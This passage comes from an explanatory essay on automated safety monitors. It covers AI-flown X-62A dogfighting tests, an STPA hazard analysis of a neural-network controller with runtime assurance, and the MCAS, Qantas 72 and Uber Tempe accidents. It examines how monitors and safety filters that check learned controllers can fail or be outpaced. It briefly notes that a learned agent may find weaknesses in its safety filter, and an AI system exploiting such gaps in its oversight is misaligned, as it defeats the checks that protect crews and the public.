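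The safety trips probably couldn't have prevented such a collision either. A published hazard analysis of the jet, discussed below, describes them as monitoring the aircraft's own state, such as its speed and its angle to the airflow. A jet can be within its limits while heading for another aircraft. To prevent collisions, the team had to rely on rules in the agent's software, a gradual build-up from defensive to head-on fights, and the pilots in both jets.

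*Autonomy for the World*, from Shield AI, one of the companies that supplied agents, gives two of the conditions for breaking off a fight: flying below 10,000 feet, or coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. Two jets 1,000 feet apart and closing head-on at 1,200 miles per hour will collide in 0.6 seconds. The separation limit can show that a fight has become too close, but it can't prevent a head-on collision, so someone or something has to predict the jets' paths earlier.

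The margin was smaller still when Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the jet in May 2024. Copp (2024) reports in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* that the aircraft raced within 1,000 feet of each other at more than 550 miles per hour. If the 1,000-foot figure is exact, the fight reached the limit that Shield AI describes. According to FlightGlobal, the Air Force said the flight controls "remained untouched" while a safety pilot sat in the back seat.

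### How often someone had to intervene

Kohler reports that during the dogfights the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the agent. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said the same of the flights leading up to them. That is encouraging, but a trip disengages the agent automatically. An agent could have set off repeated trips without a pilot ever using the switch, and the official accounts don't include the number of trips.

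Twenty-one flights are also too few to establish a low takeover rate. If an agent needed a takeover on one flight in ten, independently of the other flights, there would be about an 11% chance of seeing none in 21 flights. The agents also changed between flights, so the record covers more than one system.

Officials classified the win–loss record. Copp reports that some versions were already beating human pilots in the air. Shield AI expected its agents to win more than 90% of the fights they began on the offensive, but this was a benchmark for readiness, not a result. Colonel James Valpiani, who led the school, defined trust as achieving the aims of the fight while complying with pilots' norms for safe flying. By that standard, it matters most how often the agents broke a norm. According to a DARPA video described in Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting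 in real jet*, they never did. Shield AI says that it aimed for "near-zero safety violations" and that its agent was at first too aggressive when closing in to use its gun. Test pilots proposed a rule linking closing speed to distance, and the engineers trained the agent to follow it. The two accounts are compatible if the aggressive flying stayed within the norms, but nobody outside the programme can check this without a list of the norms and a count of violations.

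### Missiles and live targets: 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2025, students at the school flew at least five agents from Lockheed Martin in a project called Have Remy. The agents had to dodge simulated missiles. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points (separate planned trials) and says the project was the first time a Lockheed Martin AI had direct control of the jet.

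According to Aerospace America, a trial ended when the agent dodged the missile, the missile hit, or the agent exceeded safety parameters. The crew then took over and either landed or set up another trial. Exceeding the parameters was thus an expected outcome, though the article gives no figure for how often it happened.

To go left, one agent banked right and pushed the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. A human pilot would normally bank left and pull back on the stick. The agent's manoeuvre may have been within every limit, which shows why a safety pilot has trouble judging an agent by whether its flying looks normal. Taking over at every surprise will end many good trials, but a pilot who has got used to surprises may wait too long.

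In April 2026 the school tested an agent that found its target with a real sensor. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes how data from an infrared pod directed the jet to intercept another aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), apparently about the same campaign, reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights. It omits how many attempts failed and how often the crew or a trip disengaged the agent. Using the pod also added a new risk, since an error in its data could now steer the jet wrongly.

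A parallel test, HAVE HOLIDAYS, ran an outside supplier's agent on the jet's mission computer and tried stricter safety rules, meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits that a user sets.

### STPA: looking for unsafe commands

System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards in systems where every part may work as designed and an accident can still happen, for example because one part sends another a correct command at the wrong time. Analysts work through it in four steps:

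1. They list the losses to prevent, such as a death or a destroyed aircraft, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who sends commands and information to whom.
3. For each command, they ask whether it could cause a hazard if it were missing, wrong for the situation, too early or too late. Each such case is an "unsafe control action".
4. They work out how it could come about and write a requirement to prevent it.

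*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) applies this to a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, on the X-62A or a similarly equipped Learjet. A neural network flies the test aircraft into formation beside a crewed lead aircraft. The conditions are much easier than in a dogfight, with daylight, clear weather and a lead pilot who flies a planned route.

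The design has two automatic monitors. A safety filter corrects the network's commands to avoid a collision or keep the aircraft inside its permitted airspace. An "envelope monitor", which on the X-62A is the system of safety trips, checks the aircraft against its own limits. A control selector then passes on either the filtered command or the safety pilot's. The pilot supplies commands continuously so that one is ready if the selector switches.

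These are some of the unsafe control actions at the boundaries between them:

| Sender and receiver | Unsafe control action | Proposed requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Network to safety filter | Commands a collision course, because its training ignored safety limits | Penalise such commands in training, or train with the filter running |
| Network to safety filter | Sends nothing after a fault | Output a default value and notify the pilot |
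| Safety filter to selector | Sends an unsafe "correction", because a position report is wrong or the units don't match | Check inputs and outputs, and alert the pilot to a failure |
| Safety filter to selector | Sends its correction too late, because the calculation overruns | Finish within part of the time allotted to each cycle |
| Envelope monitor to selector | Switches to the pilot needlessly, because of noise near a limit | Keep the network and filter within the limits even with noise |
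| Envelope monitor to selector | Doesn't switch when the aircraft crosses a limit or the pilot asks for control | Default to pilot control after a fault |
| Envelope monitor to pilot | Shows the network in control when the pilot should be flying | Report the correct status, or follow a contingency plan |
| Pilot to selector | Reacts late after losing sight of the lead aircraft | End the test if the distraction lasts too long |

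In this design the pilot's request for control passes through the envelope monitor, so a single fault there could disable both the automatic switch and the manual one. This is why the default to pilot control matters so much. The analysis also recommends two to four redundant paths for the pilot's flight commands, but those paths don't help if the selector never switches to them.

The two monitors can also conflict. If the safety filter turned hard to avoid the lead aircraft and exceeded one of the envelope monitor's limits, the trip would cancel the escape and hand the pilot an aircraft that is about to collide. The analysis therefore requires the filter to operate entirely within the trip limits, but does not specify how much margin this takes. A wide margin means fewer trips but makes the filter intervene earlier, when the network may have been flying safely.

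The pilot alone handles some dangers. Flying through the lead aircraft's turbulent wake may be harmless for a moment but dangerous for longer, so the analysts treat staying out of it as a "soft" constraint, which the filter doesn't enforce. The pilot decides when to step in. The analysts require the crew to know this, because a pilot who thought the filter covered the wake would have no reason to watch for it.

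The design also has fallbacks for missing messages. If the network stops sending commands, the filter works from the last one. If the filter stops or the selector itself has a fault, the selector switches to the pilot.

The pilot who takes over may be in no condition to fly. According to the analysis, the network could stay within its limits and still impair the pilot physically, and one of the engineers on Have Remy called his flight "extremely nauseating". The proposed remedy is for pilots to check their health before the flight and end the test early if they suspect impairment. This works for nausea, but a pilot who has fainted can't end the test, and a trip at that moment would transfer control to an unconscious pilot. The automatic stabilising would give the pilot some time to wake up, but a backup such as Auto GCAS would be better.

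STPA doesn't estimate how likely any of these failures is. The analysis leaves the acceptable rates of missed dangers and false alarms to be set later, and many of its requirements end with an instruction to follow a contingency plan that the designers still had to write. The analysis is useful because it shows which plans they needed. It also led the team to add several signals to the design and to require a check that each trial begins far enough from the lead aircraft and the airspace boundary for the filter to work.

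### Replacing the safety pilot

The Air Force is using what it learns from the X-62A for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. In 2024 it planned a fleet of more than 1,000, with the first in operation by 2028. These aircraft keep mission software, which decides where to fly and what to do, separate from flight control software, which keeps the aircraft stable. The X-62A similarly separates the agent from the original flight control computer. In both designs, a supplier can change the mission software or agent without touching the part that keeps the aircraft in the air. HAVE HOLIDAYS tried this by adding an outside supplier's agent.

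Flight control software can block a turn that would break the wings, but it can detect that a gentle turn leads into another aircraft or across a border only if it has the relevant data and a rule for using it. On the X-62A, the safety pilot can look out of the window, and the hazard analysis includes this view as an independent check on the instruments. Removing the pilot removes this check as well as the pilot's manual control, so separating the two kinds of software covers only part of the pilot's job.

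A safety filter between them could take over another part. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes one that engineers flew on the X-62A for a week. It received the pilot's pitch and roll commands and blended them with those of a backup controller when needed for safety. The filter completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to exceed the limits. But a human was giving the commands, and a learned agent may find weaknesses that a pilot wouldn't think to test. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) paired a filter with a neural network, but only on a simulated X-62A, where the filter prevented a collision with another aircraft.

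Filters of this kind may also help with certification. Valpiani said in 2024 that there was no way to certify an aircraft flown by machine learning. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes runtime assurance as the most likely route to certification in the near term, until engineers can prove properties of the networks themselves.

It is harder to decide what the aircraft should do when the filter fails too. The contingency plans suggested in the hazard analysis for a wingman that has lost track of its lead include holding course, circling, flying to a distant point and returning to base. None of them is always safe. Holding course may lead to a collision with the lead aircraft, and an aircraft that has lost its own position can't find its way back to base. One advantage of having a pilot on board, according to Thurling and Landers,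 was that the jet needed no flight termination system like the one on the German cargo drone. An uncrewed jet may need one to protect people on the ground.

A person on the ground could keep some authority, such as choosing targets, changing the mission or ordering the aircraft home. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft* reports that SACS already allows remote control of the X-62A from the ground, and Kendall has said that humans will always oversee the use of weapons. But avoiding a collision at close range has to be handled on board. If the radio link and the operator's reaction together took one second, two jets closing at 1,200 miles per hour would be 1,760 feet nearer to each other before the aircraft responded.

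## MCAS and Qantas Flight 72: protective functions acting on false sensor data

Auto GCAS and the X-62A's safety trips can protect a pilot only if their sensors measure the aircraft's state correctly. Airliners also have protective functions that move the controls automatically, and on three flights false sensor data caused these functions to push the nose down when the aircraft was flying normally. Two of the flights, Lion Air Flight 610 on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, were on Boeing 737 MAX aircraft. Both crashed, killing all 346 people on board. The third, Qantas Flight 72 on 7 October 2008, was on an Airbus A330. Two sudden dives injured at least 119 people before the aircraft landed.

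In both cases the false data concerned the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. If the angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift, and the remedy is to lower the nose.

### What MCAS could move, and how often

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is software that Boeing added to the 737 MAX because the plane's larger engines changed how it handled at high angles of attack. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, Boeing needed MCAS to meet a certification rule on control forces near a stall. The software also made the MAX feel enough like older 737s that pilots could switch without simulator training.

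MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots use the stabiliser to trim the aircraft so it holds its attitude without constant force on the control column. The column moves the elevators, hinged panels that have less effect than a stabiliser far out of trim. The cockpit scale for the stabiliser runs from 0 (fully nose-down) to about 17 units of one degree each.

Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds and let it move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees. It later extended MCAS to low speeds, where it could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, a movement that takes about nine seconds at the normal rate. MCAS activated when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold. The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but the flight control computer in charge used only the sensor on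 its own side. Control alternated between the two computers from flight to flight.

Pilots had several ways to oppose it, and they worked differently:

- Pulling the column back normally interrupts nose-down trim on a 737. Boeing disabled this while MCAS was active, because MCAS has to trim nose-down while the pilot is pulling.
- Thumb switches on the control wheel stopped MCAS at once and could reverse the movement. But if the measured angle was still too high five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS started again.
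- Either of two cutout switches behind the thrust levers removed power from the trim motor. This stopped MCAS for good, but it also disabled the thumb switches, so the pilots had to trim by turning a wheel by hand.

The five-second reset was based on the assumption that pilots would always trim the aircraft fully. If MCAS moves the stabiliser m degrees each time and the pilot reverses p of them, the stabiliser is n(m − p) degrees out of trim after n rounds. A pilot who reverses 1.5 of every 2.5 degrees corrects most of the error, but six rounds still move the stabiliser from 6 units to its nose-down stop. A pilot who never touched the thumb switch would have faced only one activation, because trimming with the switch reset the system.

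No pilot could have worked this out from the manuals. KNKT found no information about MCAS in them, or in the crews' training.

### Lion Air 610: two crews with the same fault

The day before the crash, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor. The new one read 21 degrees too high. The MAX was supposed to warn pilots when its two sensors disagreed, but a software error made the alert work only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air, like about 80% of airlines, had not bought. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled a fix for 2020.

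On the next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's column began to shake at take-off, warning of an approaching stall. He gave control to the first officer, then compared the instruments and decided that his own were wrong. The first officer found the column too heavy to hold back. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, pointed out that the aircraft was diving. The captain cut the power with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the nose drop again and switched it off for the rest of the flight. The crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem. In his written report after landing, the captain mentioned the disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes and a warning light, but not the shaking column or the cutout switches.

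The next morning's crew had two pilots, who knew nothing of this. MCAS first acted about two minutes after take-off, when the flaps came up, and moved the stabiliser from 6.1 to 3.8 units. The aircraft lost about 600 feet. The captain asked for the flaps to go out again, which kept MCAS inactive, though there is no sign that he knew why. Some two and a half minutes later the flaps came back up, without any recorded discussion, and MCAS resumed. By KNKT's timeline, it trimmed nose-down 21 times in a little over five minutes, and each time the crew trimmed back, mostly far enough to keep the aircraft under control.

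The captain then asked the first officer to fly. He didn't mention that he had been trimming against something the whole time. The stabiliser stood at 5.4 units when MCAS next acted:

| Time since the first officer took control | MCAS trims nose-down | First officer trims nose-up | Recorded setting | Pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 8 s | 1 s | 3.5 units | |
| 21 s | 3 s | 1 s, then 4 s | 3.4 units | 65 lb |
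| 33 s | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 units | 82 lb |
| 49 s | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 units | 93 lb |
| 59 s | until the recording ended | | | |

The pull eventually reached 103 pounds, and the aircraft was still descending. KNKT notes that the first officer had shown difficulty in handling aircraft during training, and a stronger pilot might have lasted longer. But a safeguard is weak if it requires one pilot to keep counteracting MCAS and the other to guess that this is happening.

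### Why the pilots didn't know what they were fighting

Nothing in the cockpit identified MCAS as the source of the movement. The shaking column indicated a stall, even though the speed was high and the nose roughly level. Other messages showed that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The captain therefore called for the unreliable airspeed checklist, which the first officer spent minutes finding and reading. The captain's choice was sensible, but it was the "runaway stabiliser" checklist that would have led them to the cutout switches.

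The pilots had little reason to suspect a runaway stabiliser. An older function, the Speed Trim System, also moves the stabiliser automatically, most often during take-off and climb, so they were used to seeing the trim wheel turn. MCAS also stopped moving the stabiliser whenever a pilot pressed the thumb switch, which may have made the fault look less like a runaway.

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, hold the flight path with the column and then trim away the remaining force. Both Lion Air crews pulled back within about that time, but they did not consistently trim all the way back, and they either took minutes to recognise the fault or never did. Boeing had tested an unwanted activation in a simulator only up to 0.6 degrees, not 2.5, and without the false sensor reading and accompanying warnings. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated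 activations and judged them no worse than a single one because they expected pilots to trim fully each time.

Boeing therefore rated the failure "major", two steps below "catastrophic". That rating meant Boeing did not have to do the more detailed analyses that trace how a single broken part could cause the failure.

### Ethiopian 302: the cutout switches weren't enough

The left sensor on the Ethiopian aircraft failed just after take-off. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the crew tried but failed to keep the autopilot engaged, which would have kept MCAS inactive. MCAS then commanded nose-down trim four times.

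This crew did use the cutout switches, after the second MCAS command, so the third did not move the stabiliser. The switches were the only way to stop MCAS permanently, but they also cut off the electric trim, the pilots' best means of undoing what MCAS had done. The stabiliser was already well out of trim and the aircraft was flying very fast, with its engines still near take-off thrust. The air loads on the tail made the trim wheel too hard to turn by hand. A few minutes later the electric trim worked again, presumably because somebody had restored the power to get the nose up. The pilots trimmed only briefly, and the fourth MCAS command put the aircraft into its final dive.

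Ethiopian and US investigators disagreed about how to explain the accident. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) blamed "repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs" from MCAS due to a false angle-of-attack reading, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The US agency, the NTSB, objected that the Bureau had left out evidence of what broke the sensor, most likely a bird. It also called the finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent information to all 737 MAX operators four months before the crash.

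Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that the NTSB further argued the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures. It also notes that pilots had received instructions on uncommanded trim but no formal training. The NTSB may well be right, but the possibility of recovery establishes the crew's authority more than their ability to use it with a stall warning sounding and the ground close. The bird strike makes the design look worse, because birds often hit aircraft and a single strike should not be able to give software control of the stabiliser.

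### Three changes to MCAS

After KNKT published its findings, Boeing described three changes to the software. Each removes a different fault:

| Change | Fault it removes |
|---|---|
| MCAS turns on only if both sensors agree | One bad sensor could trigger it |
| It activates only once in response to a false angle of attack | Partial corrections by the pilot reset it, and the movements added up |
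| The control column can always override its largest movement | The stabiliser could overpower the elevators, so survival depended on trimming or finding the cutout switches |

The comparison alone would probably have prevented both accidents, since the Lion Air sensors differed by 21 degrees from the start. The other changes limit the damage if both sensors fail in the same way, for instance when ice jams them. A pilot who has never heard of MCAS can still hold the nose up by pulling back on the control column, which both Lion Air crews did by instinct.

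With only two sensors, the computer can't determine which is right, so it can only leave MCAS off when they disagree. Boeing can accept this because the aircraft needs MCAS only in unusual manoeuvres. The software changes don't help a crew work out what is wrong, so Boeing also committed to supplying the missing disagreement alert and revising its manuals and training.

### Qantas 72: a false reading that passed the filter

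Unlike MCAS, the A330's flight control computers compared air data, including the angle of attack, from three separate units. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) explains how false data still got past this comparison.

The obvious way to combine three readings is to take the middle one, which is what the computers did for most measurements. But two of the three angle-of-attack sensors sit close together on the right side of the nose. If the aircraft slips sideways, those two can be wrong together and outvote the correct one on the left. Airbus therefore used a different rule:

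1. The computer compares the three values 25 times a second. If one differs too much from the middle value for more than a second, the computer ignores that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
2. It normally flies by the average of sensor 1 and sensor 2, and limits how quickly this average may change.
3. If either of the two jumps away from the middle value, the computer keeps using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
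4. When the 1.2 seconds are over, it accepts the next average as it stands, without comparing the values or limiting the change.

The last step can let false data through. A spike shorter than a second starts the 1.2-second wait but does not get the unit excluded. If another spike is present when the wait ends, the computer accepts it as valid.

Qantas 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet when unit 1 began to send spikes in all its data, probably because its processor was labelling the value of one measurement as another. Two minutes later, two angle-of-attack spikes came 1.2 seconds apart. The true angle was 2.3 degrees and the spike was 50.6, so the computer used an average of about 26 degrees. This was high enough to trigger two protective functions. The computer would have treated an average above 30 degrees as impossible and switched one of them off.

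One function, which prevents stalls, moved the elevators 4 degrees nose-down. Another, which stops the nose from rising by itself at high speed, added 6 degrees. The captain pulled back on his sidestick immediately, but on an A330 the sidestick sends a request to the computers, and his input had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon and the aircraft lost 690 feet before climbing back.

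A second, gentler dive came 2 minutes and 41 seconds after the first. The nose reached 3.5 degrees down and the aircraft lost 400 feet, but the sidestick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds.

### Injuries and misleading messages

In the first dive, almost everyone who wasn't strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. Hospitals treated 53 people and admitted 12 of them. Among the occupants whose circumstances the ATSB could establish, 31% of those wearing seat belts were injured, compared with 93% of those sitting without one. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed 50 minutes after the first dive.

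The Qantas pilots had as much trouble as Lion Air's working out what was acting on their aircraft. They heard stall and overspeed warnings, which can hardly both be true in level cruise, and received so many fault messages that they could no longer work through them. Before the first dive, none of the messages pointed to the flight controls. Afterwards, the crew got a message to restart flight computer 3, which wasn't broken. Each flight computer has two channels that check each other's calculations. Computer 3's channels had sampled the spikes at slightly different moments and calculated different elevator positions, so the system diagnosed a computer fault.

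The system then passed command from one computer to the next. The second dive still happened, with a different computer in charge, because all three used the same rule for the angle of attack. As with the two channels of an emergency stop, redundancy protects only against faults that the copies don't share. After the second dive, the system had recorded enough faults to fall back to a simpler mode without the stall protection.

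Airbus first gave crews a procedure for switching off a unit that behaved like this. Pilots of another Qantas A330 used it on 27 December 2008, shutting down the unit's air data 28 seconds after the spikes began, and the flight controls were not affected. Airbus then redesigned the rule, and the maker of the air data unit agreed to improve its self-test because the unit had classified its false angles of attack as valid.

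It's hard to call the original design careless. The ATSB found only one such dive in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate that certification allowed for a failure this severe. Airbus introduced the weakness while fixing another problem it had found in flight tests, and nobody thought to test two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

### Hard and soft limits

Airbus and Boeing have long differed over how far a computer may restrict a pilot. In normal operation, Airbus's electronically controlled airliners have hard limits, such as a maximum angle of attack that the pilot can't exceed even with the stick fully back. Boeing's, such as the 777, have soft limits. The controls get heavier near the limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed it. James Albright, a pilot who writes about accidents and counts himself among Boeing's admirers, says MCAS upset those admirers because it gave "some supremacy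 to the computers".

The strongest argument for hard limits is that they help in an emergency. With them, a crew that suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back and get the steepest climb the wing can give, without judging how close they are to a stall. On an aircraft with soft limits, a frightened pilot may pull too little and hit the mountain, or pull too much and stall.

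Soft limits are better when the designers have overlooked something. A pilot might reasonably overstress the aircraft and risk bending a wing to avoid a collision. More importantly for these accidents, the computer may be wrong about where the limit is because of a faulty sensor, and a soft limit lets the pilot override it by applying extra force.

When the captain of Qantas 72 pulled back, the computers did not respond. A soft limit would have let him override them, but it is doubtful that this would have prevented many injuries. At the peak of the dive, the recorder near the middle of the aircraft measured −0.8 g, so loose passengers accelerated towards the ceiling at 0.8 times the acceleration due to gravity. At that rate they would cover a metre in half a second, and no pilot reacts much faster than that. Limiting how far and how quickly the elevators could move in response to a reading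 that had only just appeared would have been more useful.

On Qantas Flight 72, the computers overrode the pilot for seconds at a time and lost part of their authority once the faults accumulated. A lasting error would have been a stronger argument against hard limits, because the pilots could have kept pulling back on the sidestick without effect. The ATSB describes how two sensors with matching errors would outvote the correct one. Airbus had considered this case and judged it extremely improbable.

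MCAS doesn't fit well with either the hard-limit or the soft-limit philosophy. In principle it was softer than the Airbus protections, because pilots could stop it at any moment with a thumb switch or disable it with a cutout switch. But pulling on the column, the natural way to push through a soft limit, didn't stop MCAS and eventually couldn't overcome it. Two aircraft with MCAS crashed even though their pilots formally had the last word, while Qantas Flight 72 landed despite its hard limits. Whether a pilot can override a function seems to matter less than how much harm it can do before the pilot works out how to override it.

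### How much authority a sensor reading can justify

Certification rules already require that the more severe a failure's effects, the less often it may happen. In the European guidance that the ATSB cites, failures with "major" effects may occur at most once in 100,000 flight hours, those with "hazardous" effects once in 10 million, and those with "catastrophic" effects once in a billion.

An angle-of-attack sensor that gives a dangerously high false reading once in 100,000 hours is just reliable enough to trigger a function whose false activation is classed as "major". If false activation could destroy the aircraft, the sensor fails 10,000 times too often. Two such sensors would both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, which is reliable enough, provided their failures are independent. Ice or a shared maintenance error could affect both.

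During the development of MCAS, Boeing raised its authority to move the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Because MCAS could reset and activate again, repeated activations could move the stabiliser through its whole nose-down range. MCAS still relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which might have been adequate for the original function. Boeing could have kept the design safe either by using data from more sensors or by limiting the system's authority, and the redesign eventually did both.

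Better evidence can come from other kinds of data as well as from more sensors of the same kind. The ATSB suggests that the A330's computers could have compared the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch. An airliner cruising level at 82% of the speed of sound can't have an angle of attack of 50 degrees. On Lion Air 610, the high airspeed was a similar clue that the angle-of-attack reading was wrong. Another was that a pilot was pulling with 100 pounds of force, but Boeing had designed MCAS to ignore pulling because a pilot may also pull in a real stall.

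When the evidence is poor, a monitor can warn the crew or make one small correction and wait, instead of taking over. Auto GCAS doesn't intervene at all if it can't verify the jet's attitude.

The A330's stall protection was also harder to trigger below 500 feet, where a mistake would be most dangerous. There, it acted only if the angle of attack stayed too high for two seconds, by which time the computer would have excluded a unit that was persistently wrong. A false spike therefore could not push the aircraft into the ground from that height. However, the condition also delayed the protection by two seconds in a real stall, when the aircraft had the least room to recover.

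## Uber in Tempe and Cruise in San Francisco: crashes with no effective check on the planner

When Uber's automated test cars detected an emergency, their software held back hard braking for one second in case the alarm was false, a delay similar to the one in the A330's stall protection near the ground. On 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Both cars detected the person before the impact, but nothing corrected the planner in time.

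### Six seconds in Tempe

The Uber car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own ADS, which did all the driving on a mapped test route. An employee in the driver's seat, the operator, had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and from a camera that filmed the operator:

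| Time before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| about 6 s | 44 mph | The operator looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Radar detected the pedestrian, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | The software reclassified her as "other", an unknown object, and predicted that she would stay where she was |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | 44.8 mph | The classification switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times |
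| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | "Bicycle", at first stationary and then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | "Other", partly in the car's lane; the software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | "Bicycle", directly in the car's path; it was too late to steer around her, and the one-second delay began |
| about 1 s | | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | The delay ended, and an alarm sounded |
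| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | The operator turned the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had been slowing slightly, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

The pedestrian was crossing from left to right, towards the car's path, the whole time. The software couldn't detect this because it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. It then predicted that an object newly classified as a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane, and that one classified as "other" would stay still.

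Uber's system could have predicted the woman's crossing from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. It also wasn't designed to expect pedestrians to cross outside crosswalks, although Uber trained its operators for this and they told investigators that it happened routinely.

### What one second cost

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking at more than 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) of more than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. If braking within both limits could still prevent the collision after that, the car braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and began to slow down gently, because it was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

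Uber was relying on the operator during that second, but the car did not alert her when it began. She had full authority, since touching the brake or the steering wheel would have disengaged the ADS at once, but the alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for her to act.

The limit on jerk mattered as well as the delay. Judging by the recorded speeds, the pedestrian was about 22 m ahead when the emergency began, and police tests showed that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. A simple calculation gives these results for braking from that moment:

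| Braking from 1.2 s before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| None beyond the planned slowing, as happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with jerk limited to 5 m/s³ | 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with jerk limited to 20 m/s³ | 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | 17 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once | Stops just short of her |

At 5 m/s³, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², which is more time than was left before the crash. Without the delay but with the same jerk limit, the car would have hit her only about 4 mph slower. Uber later removed the delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. The last two rows are optimistic because real brakes take a moment to build up force.

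### Volvo's emergency braking

The XC90 came from the factory with an automatic emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It was active when a person drove the car and switched off whenever Uber's ADS was in control. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives two reasons. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system might have misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no arbiter to choose between braking commands from Volvo's system and Uber's.

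Neither problem was fundamental. When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on when each system would have priority. Volvo's emergency braking then stayed on in automated mode.

Volvo simulated how its warning and braking system would have responded in Tempe, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and crossing angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver did nothing, the simulated car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The car didn't need to stop to avoid her, because braking delayed its arrival and gave her time to walk clear.

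These results come from the system's manufacturer and assume perfect sensors. They also seem slightly optimistic given the system's specifications, which covered pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph and speed reductions of up to 28 mph. The Uber car was travelling at just over 43 mph. But a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, supports them. A standard XC90 driven at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The system would very probably have saved the pedestrian's life or at least improved her chance of survival.

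Uber switched off the only monitor that could brake independently of the planner. It did not fully replace the monitor's capabilities, which left the operator as the only check on the planner.

### Supervising a car that usually drives well

The operator had placed her phone at the bottom of the centre console and was streaming a television show. The NTSB found that she was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times. Her longest glance, on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash, lasted 26.5 seconds.

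An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking. The NTSB therefore named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight and safety culture as contributing factors. It also reviewed research on monitoring automation and concluded that "humans are very poor at this task".

Failures become harder for an operator to notice as they become rarer. The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, or about 800 miles. Each uneventful trip is evidence that looking away is safe, and on most trips it is. A car that needs help once a year gives its operator almost no practice and very little reason to expect trouble.

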